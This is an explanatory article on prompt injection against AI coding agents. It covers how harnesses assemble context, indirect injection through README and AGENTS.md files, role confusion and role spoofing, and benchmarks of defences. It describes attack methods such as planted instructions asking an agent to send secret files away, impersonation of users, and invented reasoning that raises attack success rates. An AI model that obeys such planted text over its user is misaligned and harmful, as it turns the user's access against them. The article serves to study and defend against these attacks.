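# Prompt injection in AI coding agents: long system prompts, tool outputs and defences

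## What is prompt injection, and how does a coding agent become exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or in addition to, the developer's and user's instructions. The attack works because the model receives both its instructions and the data it is meant to work on as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

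A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading files, running commands, editing code and continuing from the results. Coding agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because much of what they read comes from people their users have never met, such as the developers of a library, a commenter on a bug report or the owner of a web page. Any of these people could write a sentence meant for the agent instead of human readers.

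### The loop and the context

A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to open files and run tests. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user and no tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop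 works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes only 18 lines of Python. Valente also points out that the model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to rebuild the context and send it again each time. Ark resends only the last four rounds, plus a short summary of what it has already read. Codex instead keeps the old prompt intact and adds to the end of it, so a file that the agent opened at the third step is still in the context at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

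Before the agent acts, its context already holds text from several sources. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, which carry the highest authority. Ark's 33-line system prompt identifies the model as a coding assistant, lists the actions it may request and forbids it to change a file it has not read. Tool descriptions come next. Some tools belong to the harness. Others arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and whoever runs the outside server writes their descriptions. Bolin gives the example of a weather forecast server, and notes that the Codex sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

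Many projects also contain an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with build commands and conventions for agents to follow. The harness loads it as guidance. The file is stored in the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the guidance. The user's request comes last and is often a single sentence.

Codex gives each of these opening items a role label: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. Tool output enters later as a separate type of item, with an identifier that links it to the call that produced it. The label therefore shows how a text arrived, but little about who wrote it. For example, a file the user wrote yesterday and one a stranger contributed three years ago both come back as output of the same reading tool.

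### One harmless task

Valente's test tasks for Ark include a small online shop whose product catalogue has an off-by-one error in its pagination. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the failing test. The steps below follow the sequence Anthropic gives for such a request.

| Step | What the harness does | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Assembles the first context | System prompt, tool descriptions, instruction file, request | The agent's vendor, the operators of any MCP servers, the project's maintainers, the user |
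| 1 | Runs the test suite | The failing test's name, the error message, any warnings | The project's contributors and the authors of the libraries it uses |
| 2 | Searches the project for the paging function | File names and matching lines | The project's contributors |
| 3 | Opens the file that handles products | Code and comments | Everyone whose changes to that file the maintainers accepted |
| 4 | Saves the model's correction | The edit and a confirmation | The model and the harness |
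| 5 | Runs the tests again | A report that the tests pass | The same people as in step 1 |

The model then tells the user that it has fixed the bug. The user wrote only one sentence of the context. The rest came from the vendor, the model itself and many other people, all of whom were honest in this case. When Valente gave Ark this bug, the agent fixed it with six tool calls in about 18 seconds, which left hardly enough time for anyone to read the text as it came in.

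A harder bug can lead the agent to read text written by more people. It might open the original public bug report, search the web for an unfamiliar error message, or read the documentation of a package it has just installed. On a public project, practically anyone with an account can write a bug report. The agent needs this material to do its job, so a harness that withheld all outside text would make it much less useful.

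### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing into the application, as in the earliest cases. Preamble, an AI security company, reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it, and dates the first public examples to September, when Riley Goodside posted them on Twitter. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

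The programmer Simon Willison named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), by analogy with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and a program pastes them into its own query without checking them. He later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the phrase on 13 May 2022. Within days of Willison's post, strangers used the attack on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

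In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never interacts with the application plants instructions in content that it will later read on someone else's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion engines, which suggest the next lines for a programmer to accept. They sorted the attacks by how the planted text reaches the application. It can sit on a web page or in a code repository until the application retrieves it, it can arrive in an email, or a user can unknowingly copy it from the attacker's site and paste it in. Their central comparison was that, for a model that acts on what it retrieves, processing untrusted text is like running a stranger's program.

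Someone who runs a coding agent on their own laptop gains little by attacking it directly, since they could type the same commands themselves, but an outsider gains whatever access the user has. Most of the danger to coding agents therefore comes through files, web pages and other tool output. The distinction between user and outsider is less clear when an agent answers bug reports from the public, because the stranger who writes the report is also, in effect, giving the agent its task.

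Indirect injection can happen without an attacker. Willison records a case from June 2024 in which a developer built a chatbot that searched the documentation of one of Willison's own programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a gerbil. The search had retrieved old release notes that contained, as a usage example, a request to play a witty gerbil, and the model followed it as an instruction.

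### Jailbreaking and malicious code

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, but Willison argued against this in March 2024. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, typically so that a user can get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Prompt injection, on this definition, is an attack on an application, and it is possible only when the application combines trusted and untrusted text.

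A filter that learned from jailbreaks may well miss a prompt injection. In Willison's example, an email tells a personal assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The request is wrong because of who is making it, and it contains nothing offensive or dangerous for the filter to catch. The problem is more acute for coding agents, because running scripts, installing packages and sending data to a server are routine parts of software work. Prompt injection and jailbreaking do overlap, since some developers write their safety rules into the system prompt, where an injection can undermine them, and attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to get past defences against injection.

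Ordinary malicious code also differs from prompt injection, because it takes effect when a computer executes it and would do the same damage if language models did not exist. A compiler ignores a sentence planted in a comment or a README file, which becomes dangerous only when a model reads it and has the means to act. A scanner that looks for harmful programs therefore has little to detect. Greshake and colleagues add that prompt injection requires less technical skill than most earlier attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. An attacker can still combine prompt injection with malicious code, for instance by planting text that leads an agent to install a harmful package.

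### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers had a name for this sort of misuse, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write to the billing file it kept, but ordinary customers did not. Customers could, however, choose the file where the compiler saved its debugging notes. If a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills with its notes.

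Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, trace the failure to the access check. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file. But the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and the check did not establish which authority it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate privileges on their behalf.

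A coding agent fits the description closely. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run in the terminal, including build tools, package managers and the version-control system git. A stranger who plants a sentence for the agent to read has no account on the machine, but if the agent acts on the sentence, the command comes from the user's account and the operating system treats it as the user's own. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the same comparison and recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could have repaired the Tymshare compiler by making it use the customer's authority for the customer's files, but the NCSC holds that a language model can't be repaired in this way because it has no built-in distinction between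 instructions and data.

### What the ability to run commands adds

The harm an injection can cause depends on what the application can do. A translation program with no tools and no access to private data can at worst produce a silly translation. Preamble acknowledges in *5 Years of Defending AI* that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, when models had no connection to outside systems. Preamble sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in contrasting 2022 with the present, but the contrast is sound on this point.

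A chatbot's user can usually read a bad answer and ignore it. A coding agent's output, as Bolin observes, also includes the changes its tool calls make to the machine. By the time the user reads the closing message, the commands have run. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. A leaked password cannot be recalled either. Users are also asked to approve fewer actions than before. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Greshake and colleagues anticipated in 2023 that greater autonomy would increase the risk.

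### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. If 200 attempts lead an agent to send out a secret file 30 times, the rate is 15 per cent. The rate means little without a description of the test, because one experimenter may count a success as soon as the agent begins to follow the planted text, and another only when the data has left the machine. The wording of the attacks can also change the rate greatly. In a result Willison quotes from the paper *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, researchers rewrote attack texts to look less like the expected format for a given role, without changing their meaning, and average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

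Even if each attempt at prompt injection is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a text that fails against a model once will often fail again, but an attacker can also learn from each failure and change the text.

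## Why can text from a tool or file override an agent's instructions?

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Role labels, such as "user" and "tool", are the only formal sign of authority in that sequence, and nothing forces the model to respect them. The model learns from training examples that text under a user label usually calls for action and text under a tool label usually doesn't, but this habit can fail on unfamiliar text. Vendors also train models to rank sources when instructions conflict, which strengthens the habit, but software doesn't enforce it.

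Role labels are fairly hard to forge. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chat template, a set of formatting rules, converts a conversation into tokens. Each message begins and ends with special tokens that only the template can insert, and the first ordinary token inside the message names the role. If a web page contains the same characters as a special token, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens. A simple program could therefore find the role of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the word after it. The paper proves that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, can do the same with only two layers, but a trained model may not rely on this method.

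### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem, which parameterised queries largely solved. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the customer's text separately as the value for the placeholder. The database determines the structure of the command before it processes the value, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the database stores it as a name and doesn't run it.

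The repair works because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model does not. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, explains that "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so a README that the agent has opened affects the prediction through the same computation as the system prompt. If the README could not affect the output, the agent could not summarise the file or follow its naming conventions. A harness can keep file contents in a separate field, as Codex does with tool output, but the template puts that field back into the single sequence before the model processes it.

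David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that developers should plan for the remaining risk. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Since the right signal is present, the two-layer construction suggests that the obstacle is getting a large trained network to depend on it.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the problem a formal definition. Their model *g* takes a task *s* and some data *d*. The experimenter adds a probe *x*, a small unrelated instruction, to one or the other, and compares the outputs:

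sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *D* measures how much two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many cases. A model that simply joined the task and the data would behave identically both times and score zero.

Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's output probabilities, so the researchers also devised a score that needs only the model's text output. Each probe has an answer word that would hardly ever appear unless the model answered the probe. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. Among the cases where the word appears when the probe is in the instructions, the score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data.

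Nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent on 9,160 such cases, with GPT-4 at 20.8. A prompt that specified which part was data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 per cent, which still left hundreds of failures. Further training raised the average of seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but the share of legitimate probes they carried out fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent. The initial scores are probably too low, because the test used the user's message as a stand-in for data and these models had learned to obey users. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

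One likely cause is that a standard model starts by converting each token to a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, which is the same whether the token comes from a system prompt or a hostile web page. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, so that a word has a different embedding when it arrives as data. The network still has to learn how to use this signal. Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points over standard models with the same training. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another.

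Recent models also mistake the source of text when nobody is attacking them. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which the user pastes in a text and then types a casual remark on the line below. Claude Opus 4.8 worked the remark into the edited text in 19 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 32 per cent. In one edit, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned a user's complaint about a bad night into part of a technical question. Markers around the pasted text reduced the rate to 2 per cent for Opus and 11.7 per cent for GPT, and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers reduced both to zero. Without markers, Opus absorbed the remark 56 per cent of the time when it resembled the pasted text, such as a code comment typed under code. Where the boundary is unmarked, models seem to infer the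 source of text partly from its appearance, which an attacker can control.

### The README that should be obeyed

The separation score counts every instruction a model follows from its data as a failure. That suits an application that translates or classifies text, but not a coding agent. Suppose a project's README includes an instruction for contributors to run the tests before committing. A user who asks the agent to fix a bug and commit the result, without mentioning tests, would be annoyed if the agent skipped them. Now suppose a stranger adds an instruction to the same file to send the project's stored passwords to an outside server. Both instructions reach the model in one tool output, under the same role label, so even a model that read role labels perfectly couldn't use them to choose between the two.

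A rule never to follow instructions in files would prevent the theft, but it would also stop the agent from running the tests. The agent would have to ignore build steps, error messages that name a missing package, and comments warning that another program generates the file. Users would have to copy all of these into their requests, which could take as much work as doing the task themselves. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by reading at least one helpful instruction from a third party. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of them. It completed none with ProtectAI's filter, which could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

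The model therefore has to judge both where an instruction came from and whether it serves the user's request. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a detector that sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. It caught hostile instructions better than a version with only two classes, hostile and everything else. The researchers attribute this to training the detector on the contrast between helpful and hostile instructions, which can have nearly the same wording.

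Even a person can find it hard to judge the intent behind an instruction. A line that tells the agent to upload the finished program to a server may be the normal release procedure in one project and theft in another. Li and colleagues note that a web page often gives clues, since an instruction in the site's own menus deserves more trust than one in a customer review. A text file gives fewer clues. The version-control history records who added each line of the README, but a tool that reads the file normally returns only the text, so the agent would have to look up the history separately. An attacker can also write a line that appears to serve the task, such as one recommending a package that supposedly fixes the failing test.

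### Role confusion

All this assumes that the model at least distinguishes tool output from other text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested that assumption in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the differences that the labels caused in the activations.

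The researchers then ran the probe on real conversations. In one about gardening, it gave the model's own reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with all labels removed and 85 per cent with the entire conversation relabelled as user text. Across four open models, the probe still gave user-written text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text when it was placed under a tool label, and never more than a 20 per cent probability of being tool text. Inside the models, sounding like a user therefore had much the same effect as a user label, and when style and label conflicted, style usually had the stronger effect. A text's position in the context also has an effect, which matters for long system prompts.

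The researchers next checked whether this confusion correlates with successful attacks. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a request to send the file away. They framed the request in 212 ways and sampled 1,000 attempts. The agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the request registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. The correlation held even among framings that claimed the same source. It doesn't show that the confusion causes compliance, because a change of wording might affect compliance in ways that the probe doesn't capture. The four models tested are also small by current standards.

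Text can also pass for the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without further checks. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning to the planted request on the web page. Without it, the request had succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. With it, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent, so it is very unlikely that the models were weighing the argument. The change of style that Willison reported defeated most of these attacks. It also lowered the average probability of the passages registering as reasoning from 79 to 29 per cent.

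Ye and colleagues infer that models that resist ordinary injections do so mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and seldom by identifying where the text came from. This defence weakens when an attacker words an injection in a new way.

### Role spoofing

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues studied the question in newer models by testing role spoofing, in which text in a tool output impersonates the user. The text can imitate how users write, how the chat template marks a new message, or both. To separate the effect of impersonation from other reasons for complying, they measured how often a model carried out a task when the real user asked for it, then how often it did so when the request came from a spoofed message. They used office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection.

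| Model | Spoofed rate as a share of the real user's (%) | Spoofed message asks (%) | Real user asks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 104 | 30 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 48 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 62 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66 | 43 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 22 | 35 |

A share, or ratio, near 100 per cent means that the spoofed message carried about as much weight as a real one. The figure above 100 for Opus 5 is within the margin of error. The test favoured the attacker because the researchers switched off AgentDojo's default escaping of tool output, which rewrites characters such as line breaks so that they cannot pass for formatting. With the default settings restored, the attack failed against Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 86.6 per cent. In another common output format, the attack worked against both models even with escaping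 on, at ratios above 80 per cent. The way a harness formats tool output can evidently affect whether the attack works, but it is a fragile defence.

Different models mistake the source of text for different reasons. When Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool, Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost unaffected by misleading content but was misled by imitation formatting, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The answers varied with the wording of the question, so the ranking is uncertain, but style alone cannot explain role confusion in every model.

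Their explanation is that special tokens, formatting and style all indicate the same role in ordinary training data. A model can rely on any of these cues and be right almost every time, so training does little to make it prefer the one an attacker cannot forge. Fixing one weakness may leave another in place. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to resist misleading content, and it then identified the source correctly in every new test of that kind. It still scored zero against imitations of its own message format. Training on imitation formatting instead produced perfect scores on new imitations and zero on misleading content.

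They therefore proposed a detector that leaves the model unchanged. The software running the model always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare that record with a probe's reading of the model's internal activity and raise an alarm when the two disagree. They trained the probe on conversations filled with random tokens, which contain no style to learn from. On two open models, it flagged every spoofed tool output in tests of 1,000 conversations and raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean ones. Asking the model who had sent the text worked equally well until the planted text included an instruction on how to answer. Detection by asking then fell to 25 per cent on one model and zero on the other, while the probe still caught every case.

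Only someone with access to the model's activations can run such a probe, which for a closed model means the vendor. The probe also detects only impersonation. The planted line in the README isn't written as if it came from the user. A model could correctly attribute it to a file and still carry it out, in which case the probe would show no mismatch.

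## What do long system prompts and long contexts change?

Length could make a coding agent easier to hijack in three ways. A longer prompt may have more places where an outsider's text can enter. It may also contain more contradictory instructions, forcing the model to choose between them. Finally, length itself may weaken the developer's instructions and the defences, even when all the added text is harmless. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a prompt's length doesn't determine how many authors it has or how much of its text comes from outsiders.

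### How much text there is before the user types anything

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) measured the system prompts of three coding agents. The token figures below assume about four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English.

| Agent | Lines | Characters | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | 78,000 | 20,000 |
| Codex | 298 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 245 | 27,000 | 7,000 |

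The figure for Claude Code overstates the difference, because it includes the definitions of more than 15 tools. Tool definitions make up most of what some agents send. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that 1,886 releases of five agents sent to their models, starting each release in an empty directory with the same short prompt. The latest Claude Code release they captured, from August 2026, sent 74,078 characters. Tool definitions took up 57,346 of these, and the system prompt itself only 9,517. The description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, was longer than all the instructions outside the tool definitions, although the test prompt did not call for that tool.

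Tool definitions also made up 72 per cent of the latest request from Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, and 63 per cent of the one from OpenCode, an open-source agent. The share was 41 per cent for Codex and 19 per cent for Gemini CLI. Between the first and the latest captured release, requests grew 7.8-fold in Codex, 4.5-fold in Qwen Code, 2.3-fold in Claude Code and 1.4-fold in Gemini CLI, while OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter. The latest requests ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code, or about 7,000 to 31,000 tokens, before the agent had opened any project files. Safety rules, which cover permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, made up a median of only 2 to 6 per cent of the instructions outside the tool definitions.

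A harness can send much less text by loading tool definitions only when the model needs them. Release 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 definitions with a single tool for finding the others. This cut the request by 74 per cent, from 77,601 to 20,380 characters, a reduction of about 14,000 tokens. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Paixão and colleagues could not determine why because Claude Code's repository is private.

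The 18 tool definitions came with a fresh installation, so removing them did not keep out any third-party text. On-demand loading might do more for security when a user has connected several MCP servers, because their operators write their own tool descriptions. Each description would stay out of the context until the agent looked for that tool, but the technique does not check the description when it loads.

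### Where outside text enters, and with what authority

Harnesses differ greatly in how they assemble a prompt. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven of them. In a Claude Code snapshot from March 2026, fixed sections on identity, rules and tone come first, so that the provider can cache them instead of reprocessing them for every request. The sections that vary, including memory, facts about the environment and instructions from MCP servers, come after a marked boundary. Codex receives a separate main prompt for each model from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can change it without releasing a new version of the program. Pi, a small open-source agent, has a built-in prompt of only 30 to 40 lines and leaves almost all policy to the user's own files and extensions.

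The length of a system prompt is a poor guide to how exposed an agent is to prompt injection. Pi puts the repository's AGENTS.md in its system prompt, so a project with a long instruction file can easily supply most of the rules in that prompt. Claude Code's prompt is many times longer, but its vendor wrote nearly all of it.

The products also load repository files at different levels of authority:

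| Agent | Instruction file | Where the harness puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md | In a user message directly after the system prompt |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | In user messages, by an unofficial account |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | In the system prompt |
| OpenCode, Pi | AGENTS.md | In the system prompt |
| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md | In the system prompt, with a stated rank |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the instruction files in and above the working directory in full when a session starts. Files in subdirectories load when the agent first reads something there, so new instructions can enter in the middle of a task. Anthropic lists the files in load order from the broadest scope to the most specific, with a project's instructions after the user's personal ones.

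OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar order for Codex. The harness walks from the project's root folder down to the current one, takes at most one file from each folder and joins them. Files nearer the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. By default, Codex stops adding files once they total 32 KiB, or about 33,000 characters, so a repository can supply more text than Codex's own prompt, which Mason measured at 22,000 characters. An unsigned reference page, *AGENTS.md*, adds that each file arrives as a separate message under the user label.

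The system prompt of Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, ranks seven sources from highest to lowest priority: critical rules, the user, the repository's AGENTS.md, the user's own AGENTS.md, the prompt's defaults, skills and MCP servers, and external data, which the model should treat only as data. Barbaste and colleagues regard this ranking as a defence against injection, and it does give a hostile web page the lowest priority. But it ranks the repository's file by location, regardless of who wrote it, so a line that a stranger gets into that file outranks both the user's standing preferences and the vendor's defaults. The system prompt also includes recent commit titles, which the project's contributors write.

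A role label doesn't always show who wrote the text under it. Gemini CLI's model saves facts for later sessions by editing GEMINI.md or a private memory file with its ordinary editing tools, so a sentence it copied from a web page into GEMINI.md could return in a later session as part of the system prompt. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also put some of their own text under the user label, and sometimes insert a polite acknowledgement under the assistant label, though the model never wrote it. Text labelled "user" may therefore come from the harness, a repository's contributors or the actual user.

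A longer prompt gives attackers more places to inject instructions when the added text comes from more authors. This follows from how the harnesses work, and attacks through instruction files and tool descriptions have succeeded. None of these studies measured how much the effect of a hostile line depends on whether it arrives in a system prompt or a user message. Ye and colleagues found that small models often judge a text's role by its style, so the difference may be smaller than vendors intend.

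### Contradictions and forgotten rules

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and checked related blocks for conflicts using five rules, such as whether one block requires something that another forbids. Mason found 21 problems this way and labelled them by hand. Four were direct contradictions about a to-do-list tool. A general section required the agent to always use it, while the instructions for committing code and opening pull requests forbade it. In another 13, the prompt repeated a rule in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies agreed at the time, but an editor who changed one could easily miss the others.

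The remaining four concerned unclear priorities and hidden dependencies. In planning mode, for example, the harness restricted the file-editing tools while a general rule forbade editing files through the shell, which left the agent with no permitted way to edit files. Finding that problem required understanding how separate sections interact, but Mason estimates that a simple program, working much like a compiler, could have caught the other 20. A language model given contradictory instructions follows one of them without reporting an error.

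A second part of the study had a series of models read each prompt and note anything interesting. Ten models made 116 observations about Claude Code's prompt, two made 15 about Codex's and three made 21 about Gemini CLI's, which is about 12, 8 and 7 per reading. The totals are weak evidence that longer prompts contain more faults, because Claude Code's prompt had far more readings. In a correction of October 2026, Mason also acknowledged that nobody had recorded a human verdict on the individual findings, and that the Codex and Gemini readings had stopped at the first model that saw no point in continuing, while Claude Code's had stopped only after three in a row. At least one finding was real, since Google later patched a symptom of it, a loss of data in Gemini CLI's memory system.

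None of the four contradictions involves security. Mason treats injection as a separate matter, noting that a prompt could resist every attack and still contradict itself. It seems plausible that a model that already has to disregard one of its developer's instructions would be more likely to follow an attacker's, but Mason did not test this.

Repository instruction files have a similar problem and get far less professional maintenance than a vendor's prompt. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. Over a file's lifetime the number of instructions rose by 226 per cent, and the median file ended with 39. Maintainers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of removals came in wholesale rewrites, commits that removed at least three quarters of a file. In the 52 files where Chakrabarti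 could follow growth before and after a first rewrite, the median file lost 73 per cent of its instructions and then grew faster than before.

Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a rule. Adding a rule is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it was for. Removing rules one at a time doesn't reliably show which are needed, because two rules may cover the same need, and each looks unnecessary while the other is still there. In the worst case, a maintainer would have to test every combination, which for a file with 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

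The paper turns this into a simple model. The chance that a maintainer deletes an instruction at age *a*, counted in commits, is roughly the chance that someone still knows the reason for it, multiplied by the chance that it has become unnecessary. If knowledge of the reason decays geometrically, the chances of deletion add up to a finite total, and a fixed share *S* of all instructions survives for ever. With *A* additions per commit, the expected size of the file after *t* commits is then

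E|*D*ₜ| ≈ *A* · *S* · *t*

so the file grows in a straight line even if the project's needs stay the same. Fitted to the repositories, the model gives a half-life of 3.1 commits for the reason behind a rule, and puts *S* at 74.5 per cent. The data fit this better than the rival explanations that Chakrabarti tried. If rules simply went out of date, for instance, older ones should be more likely to disappear, and they were less likely to.

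The proposed remedy is to add a comment beside each instruction explaining why it is there. Maintainers can read these comments, but the working agent never receives them. In artificial tests over 51 rounds of editing, prompts without comments ended up 211 per cent larger than necessary, compared with 1.4 per cent for prompts with comments. Success at the underlying tasks was equal. Only 0.9 per cent of the instructions in real repositories recorded a reason.

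Chakrabarti does not discuss attacks, but the finding suggests that planted text in an instruction file would be hard to spot. When most lines have no recorded reason, a line planted by an outsider looks much like one that a colleague added and forgot. A reviewer who is afraid to delete the forgotten line may well leave the planted one too.

### LongPIBench: defences that worked on short texts

The best-known result on length comes from *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in long documents. Its inputs are thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas most earlier benchmarks used tens to a few hundred. The four tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, summarising an email thread and reviewing a code change. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers and GitHub pull requests.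 The attacker wants a favourable decision, so an attack on code review succeeds if the model approves the change.

The researchers tried attacks ranging from a bare instruction to text that a program had optimised against the model. Their default attack, which they call authority spoofing, impersonates someone in charge, such as a senior engineer in the code-review task. The main tests of defences used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The table compares average attack success in these tests with that on three older benchmarks, OPI, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

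| Defence | Older benchmarks (%) | LongPIBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28–67 | 98 |
| Warning in the prompt | 27–61 | 98 |
| Markers around the document | 28–63 | 96 |
| Repeating the request after the document | 28–62 | 96 |
| SecInfer, extra computation when the model answers | 0–1 | 91 |
| PromptLocate, which finds and removes planted passages | 0 | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection | 0–1 | 78 |

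The drop from near-perfect protection to 78 per cent attack success may not be due to length alone, because the tasks also differ and the attack may too. Liu and colleagues state that they used the same attack on all four benchmarks, but every figure in the right-hand column equals the average they report elsewhere for authority spoofing, a stronger attack than the one they name. When GPT-4o reviewed code, for example, authority spoofing succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the named attack 34 per cent. GPT-4o approved 27 per cent of the changes with no attack.

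A second experiment isolates the effect of length much better. The researchers kept the task, attack and model fixed and gave the model either a paper's abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the whole paper.

| Text supplied | No defence (%) | SecInfer (%) | PromptLocate (%) | MetaSecAlign 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 93 | 19 | 2 |
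| Full paper | 98 | 91 | 45 | 78 |

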